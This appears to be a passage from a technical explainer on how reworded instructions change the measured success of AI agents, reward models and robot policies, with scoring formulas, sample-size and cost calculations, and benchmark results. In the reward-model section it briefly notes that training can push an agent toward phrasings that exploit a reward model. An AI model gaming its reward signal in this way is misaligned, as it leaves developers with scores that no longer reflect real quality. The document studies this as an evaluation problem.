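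Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can interpret the feedback, so their theory does not explain why an agent would depend on particular wording. They treat differences in wording as irrelevant to learning when the meaning is the same. An agent that learns from "that was a mistake" but not from "that was the wrong move" would violate their assumption.

### What nobody has measured about LLF-Bench

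The 2023 paper contains no experiments, so it gives reasons for varying the wording but doesn't measure the effect. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues added results that compare language models and kinds of feedback, but not fixed and varied wording. They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for only ten episodes on most problem sets. At a success rate of 50%, ten episodes give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so only a very large difference in success between fixed and paraphrased wording would be detectable.

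LLF-Bench can also use one fixed template, which would make the missing experiment easy. An evaluator could tune a prompt or train an agent with that template, then test the agent with other templates on the same tasks and kinds of feedback.

Later researchers have used the idea of learning from language feedback more often than they have used this part of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on Battleship and Minesweeper. In *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025), an agent must converse in an invented language, Tinkatongue, with a partner that follows fixed rules. The partner answers a valid sentence with "koro" and the next line of the conversation. No model could have learned Tinkatongue before its publication, so the test avoids familiar sentences in a different way. But "koro" is a fixed string, and an agent could learn to react to it alone.

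### Reward models that read the answer

ALFWorld can check its goal with a logical condition, and the poem set counts syllables with a pronouncing dictionary. For an essay or a conversation with a customer, there may be no such check. Developers then often use a *reward model*, a language model that scores the answer to a request. An environment can turn that score into feedback such as "8 out of 10", but varying the feedback's wording doesn't help if the score depends on how the agent phrased its answer.

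In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. They altered the text in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, including paraphrases, typos and changes of format. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better answer, fell for models of all types and sizes. Seven of the models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

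One of these changes exposed a fixed pattern in RewardBench, the source of the pairs. In every mathematics pair, the correct answer was in a LaTeX box and the wrong one came after the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format.

Most of the 28 changes are harsher than a paraphrase, so the overall losses overstate the effect of rewording. To isolate that effect, the table shows two models that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, one in the standard way and one with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

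| Type of request | Accuracy of standard model | Its drop after paraphrasing | Drop with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 5.5 points |

The penalty clearly helped with ordinary chat and safety but made little difference to the other two. It also lowered accuracy on the original text by about 2 to 6 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand, so faulty paraphrases may have caused part of the drops.

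Newer results are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted when the answers were paraphrased. The benchmark's better and worse answers were already similar in wording and style, so paraphrasing may have had fewer superficial cues to remove.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models as judges. It also had them score identical text repeatedly, a check that the other studies lack. On answers to requests about security threats, the judges gave the expected score to 57.5% of paraphrases, compared with 83.3% for repeated text. On student essays, they did so for 60% of paraphrases and 37.5% of repeated text. The judges scored identical essays so inconsistently that their errors on essays can't be attributed to wording. Each test used only about ten answers, so even the difference on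 security threats is uncertain.

Rewording the question put to a judge can also change its verdict on the same answer, according to *JudgeSense* (2026). The paper warns against simply subtracting a judge's ordinary inconsistency from its inconsistency under rewording. Rewording can add little inconsistency to a judge that already contradicts itself often, so the subtraction can make that judge look insensitive to wording.

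Average drops may understate the problem in training, because training an agent on a reward model favours whatever phrasing the model scores highest. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for rewordings that kept the meaning of two answers but reversed a model's preference, and found them for several recent models. The search kept only successful reversals, so it doesn't show how common they are. But training carries out a similar search, and an agent may need only a few such phrasings to exploit the reward model.

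Measuring only preferences between two answers can also miss changes that matter in an environment. If rewording lowers both scores by the same amount, the preference stays the same, but an environment that writes "well done" for any score above 0.8 may now write "try again". Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found a related effect without rewording anything. For each request, they shifted the scores of all its answers by the same amount, which left their ranking unchanged, and then selected the top 30% of answers across all requests. For all six of their main reward models, the answers selected after the shift had lower helpfulness ratings than those selected before it, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An evaluator who turns scores into reward text should therefore check how far the scores move when an answer is reworded, especially near the thresholds where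 the message changes.

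## Scoring the test, choosing sample sizes and counting the cost

Suppose an agent attempts five household tasks, each in the original wording and in four rewordings. In these invented results, 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Task | Original | Verb synonym | Polite request | Object synonym | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book on side table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot mug in cabinet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
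| Cold tomato on counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two pillows on sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean pan on stove | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The formulas below summarise this table in several ways. *y*ᵢⱼ is the result for task *i* with wording *j*, where *j* = 0 is the original wording. *N* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of paraphrases.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
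|---|---|---|
| Success on the original, *S*(*w*₀) | (1/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ₀ | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Average success over paraphrases, *P* | (1/*Nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≥₁ *y*ᵢⱼ | 11 of 20, or 55% |
| Paraphrase gap | *S*(*w*₀) − *P* | 25 points |
| Relative drop | (*S*(*w*₀) − *P*) / *S*(*w*₀) | 31% |
| Expected success | Average of all *y*ᵢⱼ, including the original | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Success on every wording | (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ | 1 of 5, or 20% |
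| Success on at least one wording | (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Worst wording | minⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢⱼ | 20% (object synonym) |

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses expected success, success on every wording and success on at least one wording to study how language models answer questions. It found that the average can stay stable while many individual answers change. When school mathematics problems were reworded for GPT-3.5-Turbo and its most common answer across the wordings was used, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but that answer differed from the model's original answer on 12.7% of the problems.

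The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If each user phrases a request once, average success across wordings is the most useful. Success on every wording matters more when a single failure could cause a large loss, for example when the agent makes payments. Success on at least one wording helps diagnose failures. The agent cleaned the pan when the instruction used a different verb, so unless that was luck, it has the skill and failed for another reason.

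Kim and colleagues introduced another measure, PRIDE, with LIBERO-Para, because a plain success rate counts an easy paraphrase as much as a hard one. Under PRIDE, a failure earns nothing and a success earns the paraphrase's distance from the original:

distance = 1 − ½ (keyword similarity + structural similarity)

For keyword similarity, a program matches each content word in the original to the closest word in the paraphrase, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and averages the results. For structural similarity, it compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences. It divides the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the total number of nodes in both, then subtracts the result from 1. If "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cooktop", the tree stays the same and structural similarity is 1. If the cosine similarity of "stove" and "cooktop" is 0.6, keyword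 similarity is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and the distance is 0.1.

Suppose the four rewordings in the invented table have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent earns 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.3 out of a possible 4.0, or 57.5%. (Kim and colleagues' formula covers a single episode, but their published totals fit this kind of division.) This is slightly higher than the plain average of 55%, even though the agent failed four of five tasks with object synonyms. Replacing one noun barely changes the sentence, so those failures take little off the score. PRIDE measures how different a paraphrase looks rather than how hard it is for an agent. A success rate for each kind of rewording is easier to interpret.

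### How chance affects the stricter measures

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, regardless of wording. It will succeed on all five wordings in only 0.9⁵ = 59% of tasks, and on all ten wordings in only 35%. The share of tasks an agent passes on every wording therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the number of wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in real models, which gave more distinct answers to a question with each additional paraphrase, up to five.

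For a fair comparison, the evaluator can run the original wording five times and measure the share of tasks in which the agent succeeds every time. If that share is also 59%, rewording has not lowered the agent's score.

When many wordings are compared, chance makes the worst one look worse than it is and the best one look better. The evaluator can avoid this by finding the worst wording on half of the tasks and measuring it on the other half. Prompt rankings can also easily change between samples. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions and that rankings were especially unstable with small budgets.

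*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of a results table into the variance between tasks' success rates and the average variance within a task. In the invented table, this gives 0.24 = 0.08 + 0.16, so two thirds of the variance is within tasks. But with one run per wording, the within-task part includes chance as well as the effect of wording, and *Brittlebench* treats it as an upper limit on that effect. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the task or wording, would have about 80% of its variance within tasks.

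### The bias in a capped ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to paraphrases with a ratio that can't exceed 1:

*R* = min(*P* / *S*(*w*₀), 1)

For the invented table, *R* = 55/80 = 0.69. The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it also introduces a bias. When rewording makes no difference to an agent, chance puts the measured ratio above 1 about half the time and below 1 the other half. The cap turns every value above 1 into exactly 1 and leaves the lower values as they are, so the average falls below 1. If the uncapped ratio has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the expected score is

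E[*R*] = 1 − σ/√(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.4σ

With σ = 0.08, a fully robust agent scores about 0.97 on average. This much noise is realistic, since it would occur if an agent with a 70% chance of success in every game played ALFWorld's 134 unseen games once in the original wording and once reworded.

The bias is larger for weaker agents because their ratios are noisier. On the same 134 games, a robust agent with a 90% success rate would average about 0.98, and one with a 30% success rate about 0.93. A developer who compares an old model with a new one could therefore see the robustness score rise when only the success rate has changed. Rabanser and colleagues wanted their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one is not fully independent.

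They also average *R* with two similar ratios, one for tool faults and one for changes to the environment. The cap lowers all three, so averaging them doesn't cancel the bias. Reporting the paraphrase gap or the uncapped ratio, with a confidence interval, avoids this bias and also shows when a rewording helps the agent, which the cap hides.

### Why more tasks do not make up for a single template

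Many benchmarks put every task into the same template. To see how this affects the uncertainty of a score, suppose that each result is the sum of an overall success rate μ, a task effect *a*ᵢ and a template effect *t*ⱼ:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ

Here μ is the average over all tasks and templates the evaluator could have chosen. The task and template effects are independent, with standard deviations σₐ and σₜ.

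If all *N* tasks use template 1, the mean score is μ, plus the average of *N* task effects, plus *t*₁. Averaging reduces the variance of the task effects to σₐ²/*N*. But the same *t*₁ is in every result, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and it adds its full variance σₜ². If the evaluator instead divides the tasks evenly among *V* templates, the mean contains the average of *V* template effects:

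Var(mean) = σₐ²/*N* + σₜ²/*V*

This example uses σₐ = 0.4 and σₜ = 0.05. A yes-or-no result with an 80% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.4, so σₐ covers both variation in task difficulty and chance within a run.

| Design | Runs | Variance from tasks | Variance from templates | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one template | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.057 |
| 2,000 tasks, one template | 2,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
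| 200 tasks, five templates | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.036 |
| 200 tasks, a different template for each | 200 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 | 0.029 |

Running ten times as many tasks on one template barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original number of runs across five templates reduces it by more than a third.

Evaluators usually leave out the template term, and this omission matters more as the number of tasks grows. With 200 tasks on one template, a nominal 95% interval would contain μ about 66% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the interval is much narrower but still centred on the score for that template, so it would contain μ about 27% of the time.

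*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same effect in real data, where language models judged which of two chatbots had answered better. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% intervals contained the target in only 78% of samples of 2,000 matches. Part of that error comes from the choice of judge, not the prompt's wording.

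The template effect can also be small. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing measured accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt terms accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the mean. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many responses were cut off before the answer. If Messing had counted those responses as wrong, the prompt terms' share of the variance would have risen to 70%. An evaluator who estimates σₜ from a small pilot study should check the paraphrases first, because one faulty template can dominate the estimate.

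For agents, Messing treats each *harness* (the program that supplies the system prompt, tools and agent loop) as a different prompt. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but none once Messing includes the variation between tasks and harnesses. But harnesses differ in more than wording, so paraphrases alone would probably widen the intervals less.

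A single template does less damage when the goal is to rank agents. If a template raises two agents' scores by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) therefore recommends separate reliability coefficients for rankings and for absolute scores. Both have the form

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + error variance)

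The error variance for rankings includes only effects that can change the order, while the error variance for absolute scores also includes effects that shift every score together. A benchmark with one template may be good enough to show that agent A is better than agent B, but not that A completes 80% of household tasks.

### Paired runs

Dividing 200 tasks among five templates gives a good estimate of average success but leaves only 40 tasks for each template. The difference between two templates then has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the evaluator can't tell which template lowers the success rate. The evaluator also can't calculate how often the agent succeeds at a task under all five templates, because it attempts each task under only one.

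To measure the paraphrase gap, it is better to use *paired runs*, in which the agent attempts every task twice from the same starting state, once in the original wording and once reworded. Suppose it does this for 200 tasks:

| | Succeeds when reworded | Fails when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the original | 136 | 24 |
| Fails on the original | 8 | 32 |

The success rate falls eight points, from 80% to 72%. If the evaluator treats the two rates as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points and the p-value is about 0.06. McNemar's test, which C-BOD also uses, considers only the 32 tasks whose result changed. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen by chance only 0.7% of the time, so with this test the same data give fairly strong evidence of a real drop.

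*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates a similar advantage for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and eight points in a typical paired one. If the evaluator also averages many runs of each problem, two to four points are enough.

Reruns help less without pairing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark, so differences between tasks accounted for 59 to 95% of the variance in single results. Reruns can't reduce that part, and even an unlimited number would lower the standard error of one model's score by only 3 to 23%. Pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, so a larger share of the remaining variance comes from chance, which reruns can reduce.

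Li and colleagues used paired runs in their robot study, with the same initial states in the same order. When they ran one configuration twice on 500 episodes, the results disagreed on 4% of them, and they calculated that the smallest effect they could detect was 2.6 points. Each LIBERO group has only ten tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to have similar results, so 500 episodes contain less information than 500 separate tasks would. The researchers therefore recalculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which widened the interval for one loss on LIBERO-Goal from 1.6–6.4 points to 0.8–8.4 points. An evaluator who gives an agent several paraphrases of each task should also resample whole tasks.

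The number of tasks a paired test needs depends on the size of the gap *g* and on the share *d* of tasks whose result changes in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level,

*N* ≈ 7.8 × *d* / *g*²

In the example above, *d* is 32/200 = 0.16. At that value, a test needs about 125 tasks to detect a ten-point gap, 500 for five points and 3,100 for two points. ALFWorld's 134 unseen games are therefore enough for a ten-point gap but not for a five-point one, unless the evaluator adds more paraphrases or repeated runs.

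### Many wordings on a small budget

Much of the research on testing with many wordings uses language models that answer in a single turn. Each run costs little, so researchers can try hundreds of templates. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks to see whether the choice of template changes which model comes out best. For 25 of the tasks, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write about 200 templates per task and removed the faulty ones by hand.

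Agreement between templates, measured with Kendall's *W*, ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. *W* is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one template and ninth with another.

The scoring method may have exaggerated some of these differences, because many of the tasks required an exact match with the expected answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) points out that simple scoring rules often fail when a model answers in an unexpected format, and uses a language model to judge answers instead. Agent tests that check the final state of the world, as ALFWorld does, avoid this problem.

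Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different measures for different purposes. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product should look at the score with the best template and confirm it on new examples. Developers of general-purpose models should report the average. For a platform that needs both, they suggest a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

With the four paraphrases in the invented table, this is 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

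They also found that removing the faulty templates, 10 to 16% of the total, hardly changed the rankings, and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable for rankings, since a faulty template is likely to lower every model's score, but faulty templates would still inflate a single agent's paraphrase gap.

Running every task with 200 templates would be far too expensive for most agents. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many templates from a small share of the possible runs:

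1. Choose pairs of templates and tasks at random, but make sure that each template and each task gets about the same number of runs.
2. Give every template *j* an ease θⱼ and every task *i* a difficulty βᵢ, and fit them to the results so that the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(βᵢ − θⱼ)).
3. Use these probabilities to fill in the missing results, then calculate each template's average.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how scores varied across 100 templates using as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. It needed few runs to estimate the median score but more to estimate the extremes, including scores for the worst wordings, which an evaluator may care about most.

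The formula also assumes that a template makes every task easier or harder in the same way. This is plausible for a change of layout, but an object synonym can make an agent fail tasks that involve a book without affecting those that involve a mug. An evaluator using PromptEval on an agent should first check its predictions against runs it was not fitted to.

Later methods save runs in other ways:

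- *N²* (2025) fills in missing results by borrowing from similar models and tasks. In its main example only 30% of the entries are missing, so the saving is modest.
- *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the results so far to choose which prompts to run next. In a simulation, it identified the better of two systems 84% of the time, compared with 73% for taking prompts in turn on the same budget.
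- *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier models' results to select questions. At best, its estimates were as precise as those from five times as many randomly chosen questions.
- *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which judgements will stay the same under rewording, and tries several prompts only on the others. This reduced the average number of calls from 5 to 1.99.

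Methods that learn from earlier models can miss a weakness that those models lacked. If earlier agents coped well with object synonyms, a classifier may skip the runs in which a new agent would fail. Running a random subset in full would reveal this.

*EarlyEval* (2026) was designed for agents and stops a run once its outcome looks predictable. Here too, an evaluator should test the predictor on complete runs with reworded instructions. An agent that doesn't recognise "novel" may search longer and look likely to fail, but still find the book.

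### What a test costs

Li and colleagues paid less than a cent per paraphrase, so agent runs account for almost the whole price of a test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price, a test with 200 tasks would cost:

| Design | Runs | Price | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
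| Original wording only | 200 | $368 | Success on the benchmark's own text |
| One random wording per task | 200 | $368 | Average success |
| Original and one random paraphrase | 400 | $736 | Paraphrase gap |
| Original twice and one random paraphrase | 600 | $1,104 | Paraphrase gap and ordinary noise |
| Original and four paraphrases | 1,000 | $1,840 | Success on every wording and on each kind |
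| Original and four paraphrases, three runs each | 3,000 | $5,520 | The same, with chance separated from wording |

In the same leaderboard's data for SWE-bench Verified, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that agents cost between $0.08 and $32 per task, depending on the model and the software around it. According to more recent figures in *EarlyEval*, one pass over SWE-bench Verified with a frontier model costs several hundred dollars. For SWE-bench Multimodal, the most expensive of three models cost over $2,200 per pass, so running the original twice and one paraphrase once would cost more than $6,600.

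Published prices can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run of 50 tasks as $41.76, compared with the published $489.29. The figures differed because the two calculations treated cached prompt text differently, and providers usually bill that text at a lower rate. Running about twenty tasks and checking the actual bill before choosing the size of a test is safer.

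One random paraphrase per task is enough for many purposes. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average performance of OpenAI's models this way, drawing a random template for each example and repeating the procedure 20 times. If the evaluator draws from a large pool of checked paraphrases, the effects of individual wordings mostly average out. Pairing each paraphrase with the original also lets the evaluator measure the paraphrase gap.

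A small random sample often misses rare failures. If 5% of wordings break an agent, ten random wordings will miss all of them 60% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Evaluators can find failures with fewer tests by choosing the kinds of rewording most likely to cause trouble, such as object synonyms. They should report those results separately, because a sample chosen for difficulty doesn't give an estimate of average success.

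## How much rewording costs the agents tested so far

When wording changed, agents lost anywhere from almost none to about half of their successes. The loss depends on which words change, how large the model is and how many ways the agent can go wrong in the environment. Small language models in a household game and robots lost the most. Stronger models seem to lose less, but researchers have tested them on fewer tasks or with less carefully checked paraphrases.

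### Text agents in a household game

The most detailed results for text agents come from ALFWorld-Para, which contains 6,554 reworded instructions. Kim and colleagues tested 15 agents on every instruction three times, using rooms from ALFWorld's "seen" set so that only the wording was new. Five agents were general-purpose language models that received a prompt but no training on the game. The other ten used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, eight trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning and two without that training.

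The training methods were PPO and three newer ones. GRPO compares each run with other runs of the same task, GiGPO also compares individual steps, and StraTA has the agent write a strategy before it acts. The table shows success rates for ten of the agents. In the "Action reworded" column, object names are unchanged.

| Model | Training on ALFWorld | Original | All paraphrases | Action reworded | Object synonyms |
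|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3, 24 billion | None | 80.7% | 63.8% | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | None | 82.1% | 60.1% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | None | 63.9% | 49.0% | 59.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None | 54.0% | 29.0% | 46.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% | 73.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GRPO | 75.8% | 50.9% | 68.4% | 19.7% |
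| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% | 89.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | StraTA | 92.1% | 62.5% | 89.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 84.4% | 53.8% | 78.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | StraTA | 91.6% | 53.2% | 84.4% | 7.0% |

Rewording lowered every agent's success rate by 21 to 52% of its original value. These relative drops can make weak agents look especially fragile. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 43% of its success rate, twice the share that Mistral Small 3 lost. But Llama's drop was smaller in percentage points, 13.6 against Mistral's 16.9, because it had completed only 31% of the tasks before the rewording.

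The 7-billion-parameter GiGPO agent led Qwen3 by 13.7 points with the original wording and by 1.7 with paraphrases. These two agents ran in different software with different prompts, and Kim and colleagues write in their appendix that they do not compare success rates across codebases. The 7-billion-parameter PPO and GRPO agents ran in the same software, so comparing them is more reliable. PPO led GRPO by 10.2 points on the original instructions but trailed it by 1.1 on the paraphrases.

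Most of the loss comes from object synonyms. Of the 29 kinds of paraphrase, nine reword only the action, ten add a word to the object's name and ten replace the name. The GiGPO agent succeeded in 86.8% of episodes with an added word, so its loss of 34 points breaks down as follows:

(9/29) × (95.8 − 89.2) + (10/29) × (95.8 − 86.8) + (10/29) × (95.8 − 12.1) = 2.0 + 3.1 + 28.9

Synonyms account for 85% of the total. For Mistral Small 3, the same calculation gives about three quarters.

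The overall loss therefore depends heavily on how many synonyms the benchmark contains. If users replaced an object's name with a synonym in 10% of requests, and the other kinds of rewording kept their present proportions, the GiGPO agent would succeed about 80% of the time and Qwen3 about 71%. Qwen3 would overtake it only if about 40% of requests contained synonyms. Anyone choosing between two such agents needs to estimate how often users will use synonyms, which can't be determined from a benchmark's average.

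Rewording the action usually lowers the success rate much less, as long as the sentence still contains the verb or an explicit request. Questions and hints are harder for the agents. With a word added to the object's name, the 1.5-billion-parameter StraTA agent succeeded in 71.3% of episodes on average, but in 58.0% when the instruction was a question and 55.3% when it was a hint.

### Knowing a word and acting on it

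Reinforcement learning on a dozen templates barely changed how well the models recognized synonyms, such as "novel" for "book", in Kim and colleagues' vocabulary test. The 7-billion-parameter models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right label both before and after training, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models matched about half. Both sizes still did badly with synonyms in the game, where the larger models' better vocabulary barely helped them.

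When the instruction used a synonym for the target object's name, the agents often failed to take the object even when it was in view. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents took the target at steps where it was in view and not yet taken. The trained agents took it at over 90% of these steps when the instruction used the original name, but at only 20 to 56% when it used a synonym. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model took it at 41.3% of these steps with synonyms, and some of its trained versions did worse.

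This rate counts steps, so a few long failures can pull it down. Suppose eight agents take the book as soon as they see it, while two see it sixteen times each and never take it. The rate is then 8 out of 40, or 20%, although eight of the ten agents picked up the book. In ALFWorld-Para, though, the success rates with synonyms are also low, so a few long failures can't fully explain the low rate.

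Another reason for the low success rates is that ALFWorld-Para replaces both names in the instruction. An agent told to "put a novel in the end table" has to recognise that "novel" means the book and "end table" means the side table. If it recognised each one 36% of the time, independently, it would recognise both 13% of the time, which is about the share of its original success that the GiGPO agent keeps. Renaming one object at a time would show how much each new name lowers the success rate.

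Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents know what the synonyms mean but fail to connect them to objects they find while exploring. The strongest evidence is that success recovered considerably when a separate program replaced the synonym with the matching label from the room.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the problem. In the same software, StraTA training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success from 22.5% to 89.6% when objects kept their names, but only from 4.4% to 15.0% when they were renamed, so most of the benefit depended on familiar names. However, the untrained model was already about five times as likely to succeed with the original names, and training raised that ratio only to about six. The dependence on labels was therefore mostly there before training, although renaming lowered success by 75 points after training, compared with 18 before.

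Model size, or something that comes with it, may matter more. The three general-purpose models with at least 14 billion parameters kept 39 to 55% of their original success when synonyms replaced the names, while the two smaller ones kept about 10%. The study did not include a large model trained on ALFWorld, so it doesn't show whether such training would remove the larger models' advantage.

### The same pattern in science tasks

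Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in the science game ScienceWorld. They reworded 82 instructions in the same 29 ways and tested four 7-billion-parameter agents trained on the game. ScienceWorld scores range from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress.

| Training | Original | All paraphrases | Object synonyms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 45.2 | 38.1 | 26.5 |
| GRPO | 30.7 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
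| GiGPO | 63.7 | 50.8 | 36.0 |
| StraTA | 63.9 | 55.3 | 42.5 |

Synonyms again caused most of the drop in score. Rewording only the action left the average score almost unchanged, at 50.4 to 52.2 against 50.9 for the original, and even questions and hints made little difference. ScienceWorld instructions often have several sentences, and each paraphrase changes the form of only one, so the rest still describe what to do.

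The vocabulary test gave a similar result. The untrained model matched 71.2% of the new names correctly, and the trained models matched between 69.8% and 73.5%. All four agents still picked up objects less reliably when the instruction used a synonym.

Overall, the agents lost 10 to 20% of their original scores, less than in ALFWorld. Partial credit may explain some of this, since an agent that fails to recognise one object can still earn points for other steps. The GRPO agent's loss of 10% is also misleadingly small. Its score rose from 30.7 to about 36 for most kinds of action rewording, so either its score on the original text was low by chance or that text was harder for it. Measured from 36, its loss would be over 20%.

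### Robots

Robots that follow instructions show a similar weakness. For LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues tested seven configurations of vision-language-action models on 4,092 paraphrases of ten instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same paraphrases three times on six publicly released robot models. Two of those, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

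The table combines results from the two studies. For the two models that appear in both, the figure from the LIBERO-Para paper comes first. UnifoLM-VLA-0, GR00T-N1.7, Cosmos Policy and FastWAM appear only in the second study.

| Robot model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Paraphrase gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 points |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8%, 97.9% | 76.0%, 75.7% | 22.8, 22.2 points |
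| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 points |
| π0.5 | 97.6%, 97.9% | 71.4%, 71.3% | 26.2, 26.6 points |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 points |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 points |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 points |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 points |

These models score within three points of each other on the original instructions but up to 36 points apart on the paraphrases. The studies' results for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 agree closely, which is reassuring because different teams ran the tests.

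Wang and colleagues measure their gaps from an average over four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table uses only LIBERO-Goal, the group that the paraphrases reword, which changes the gaps by at most about 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six setups close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison: π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM. Scores on the paraphrases differ by up to 23 points among those three, so the large spread doesn't depend on the less faithful setups. UnifoLM-VLA-0's small gap rests on weaker evidence, since they class that result as a near-reproduction.

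Replacing an object's name with a synonym was again the main problem, lowering success by 20 to 51 points. Phrasing the instruction as a question or a hint also lowered success, which averaged about 48% across the seven configurations, compared with 82.7% when the action kept its original wording. Synonyms appear in 22 of LIBERO-Para's 43 combinations, compared with 10 of 29 in ALFWorld-Para, so the average losses on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

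Training on more tasks did not help. A second version of OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks as the one in the table, lost almost the same amount, 32.4 points. The extra tasks added more instructions, but each task still had only one wording.

A robot can fail by attempting the wrong task or by attempting the right one clumsily. To tell these failures apart, Kim and colleagues averaged the arm's path over the successful runs of each task. They then measured how far each failed run strayed from that average path using dynamic time warping, which can compare two paths even if the robot moves faster along one of them. They counted a failed run as a planning failure if it strayed further than any successful run.

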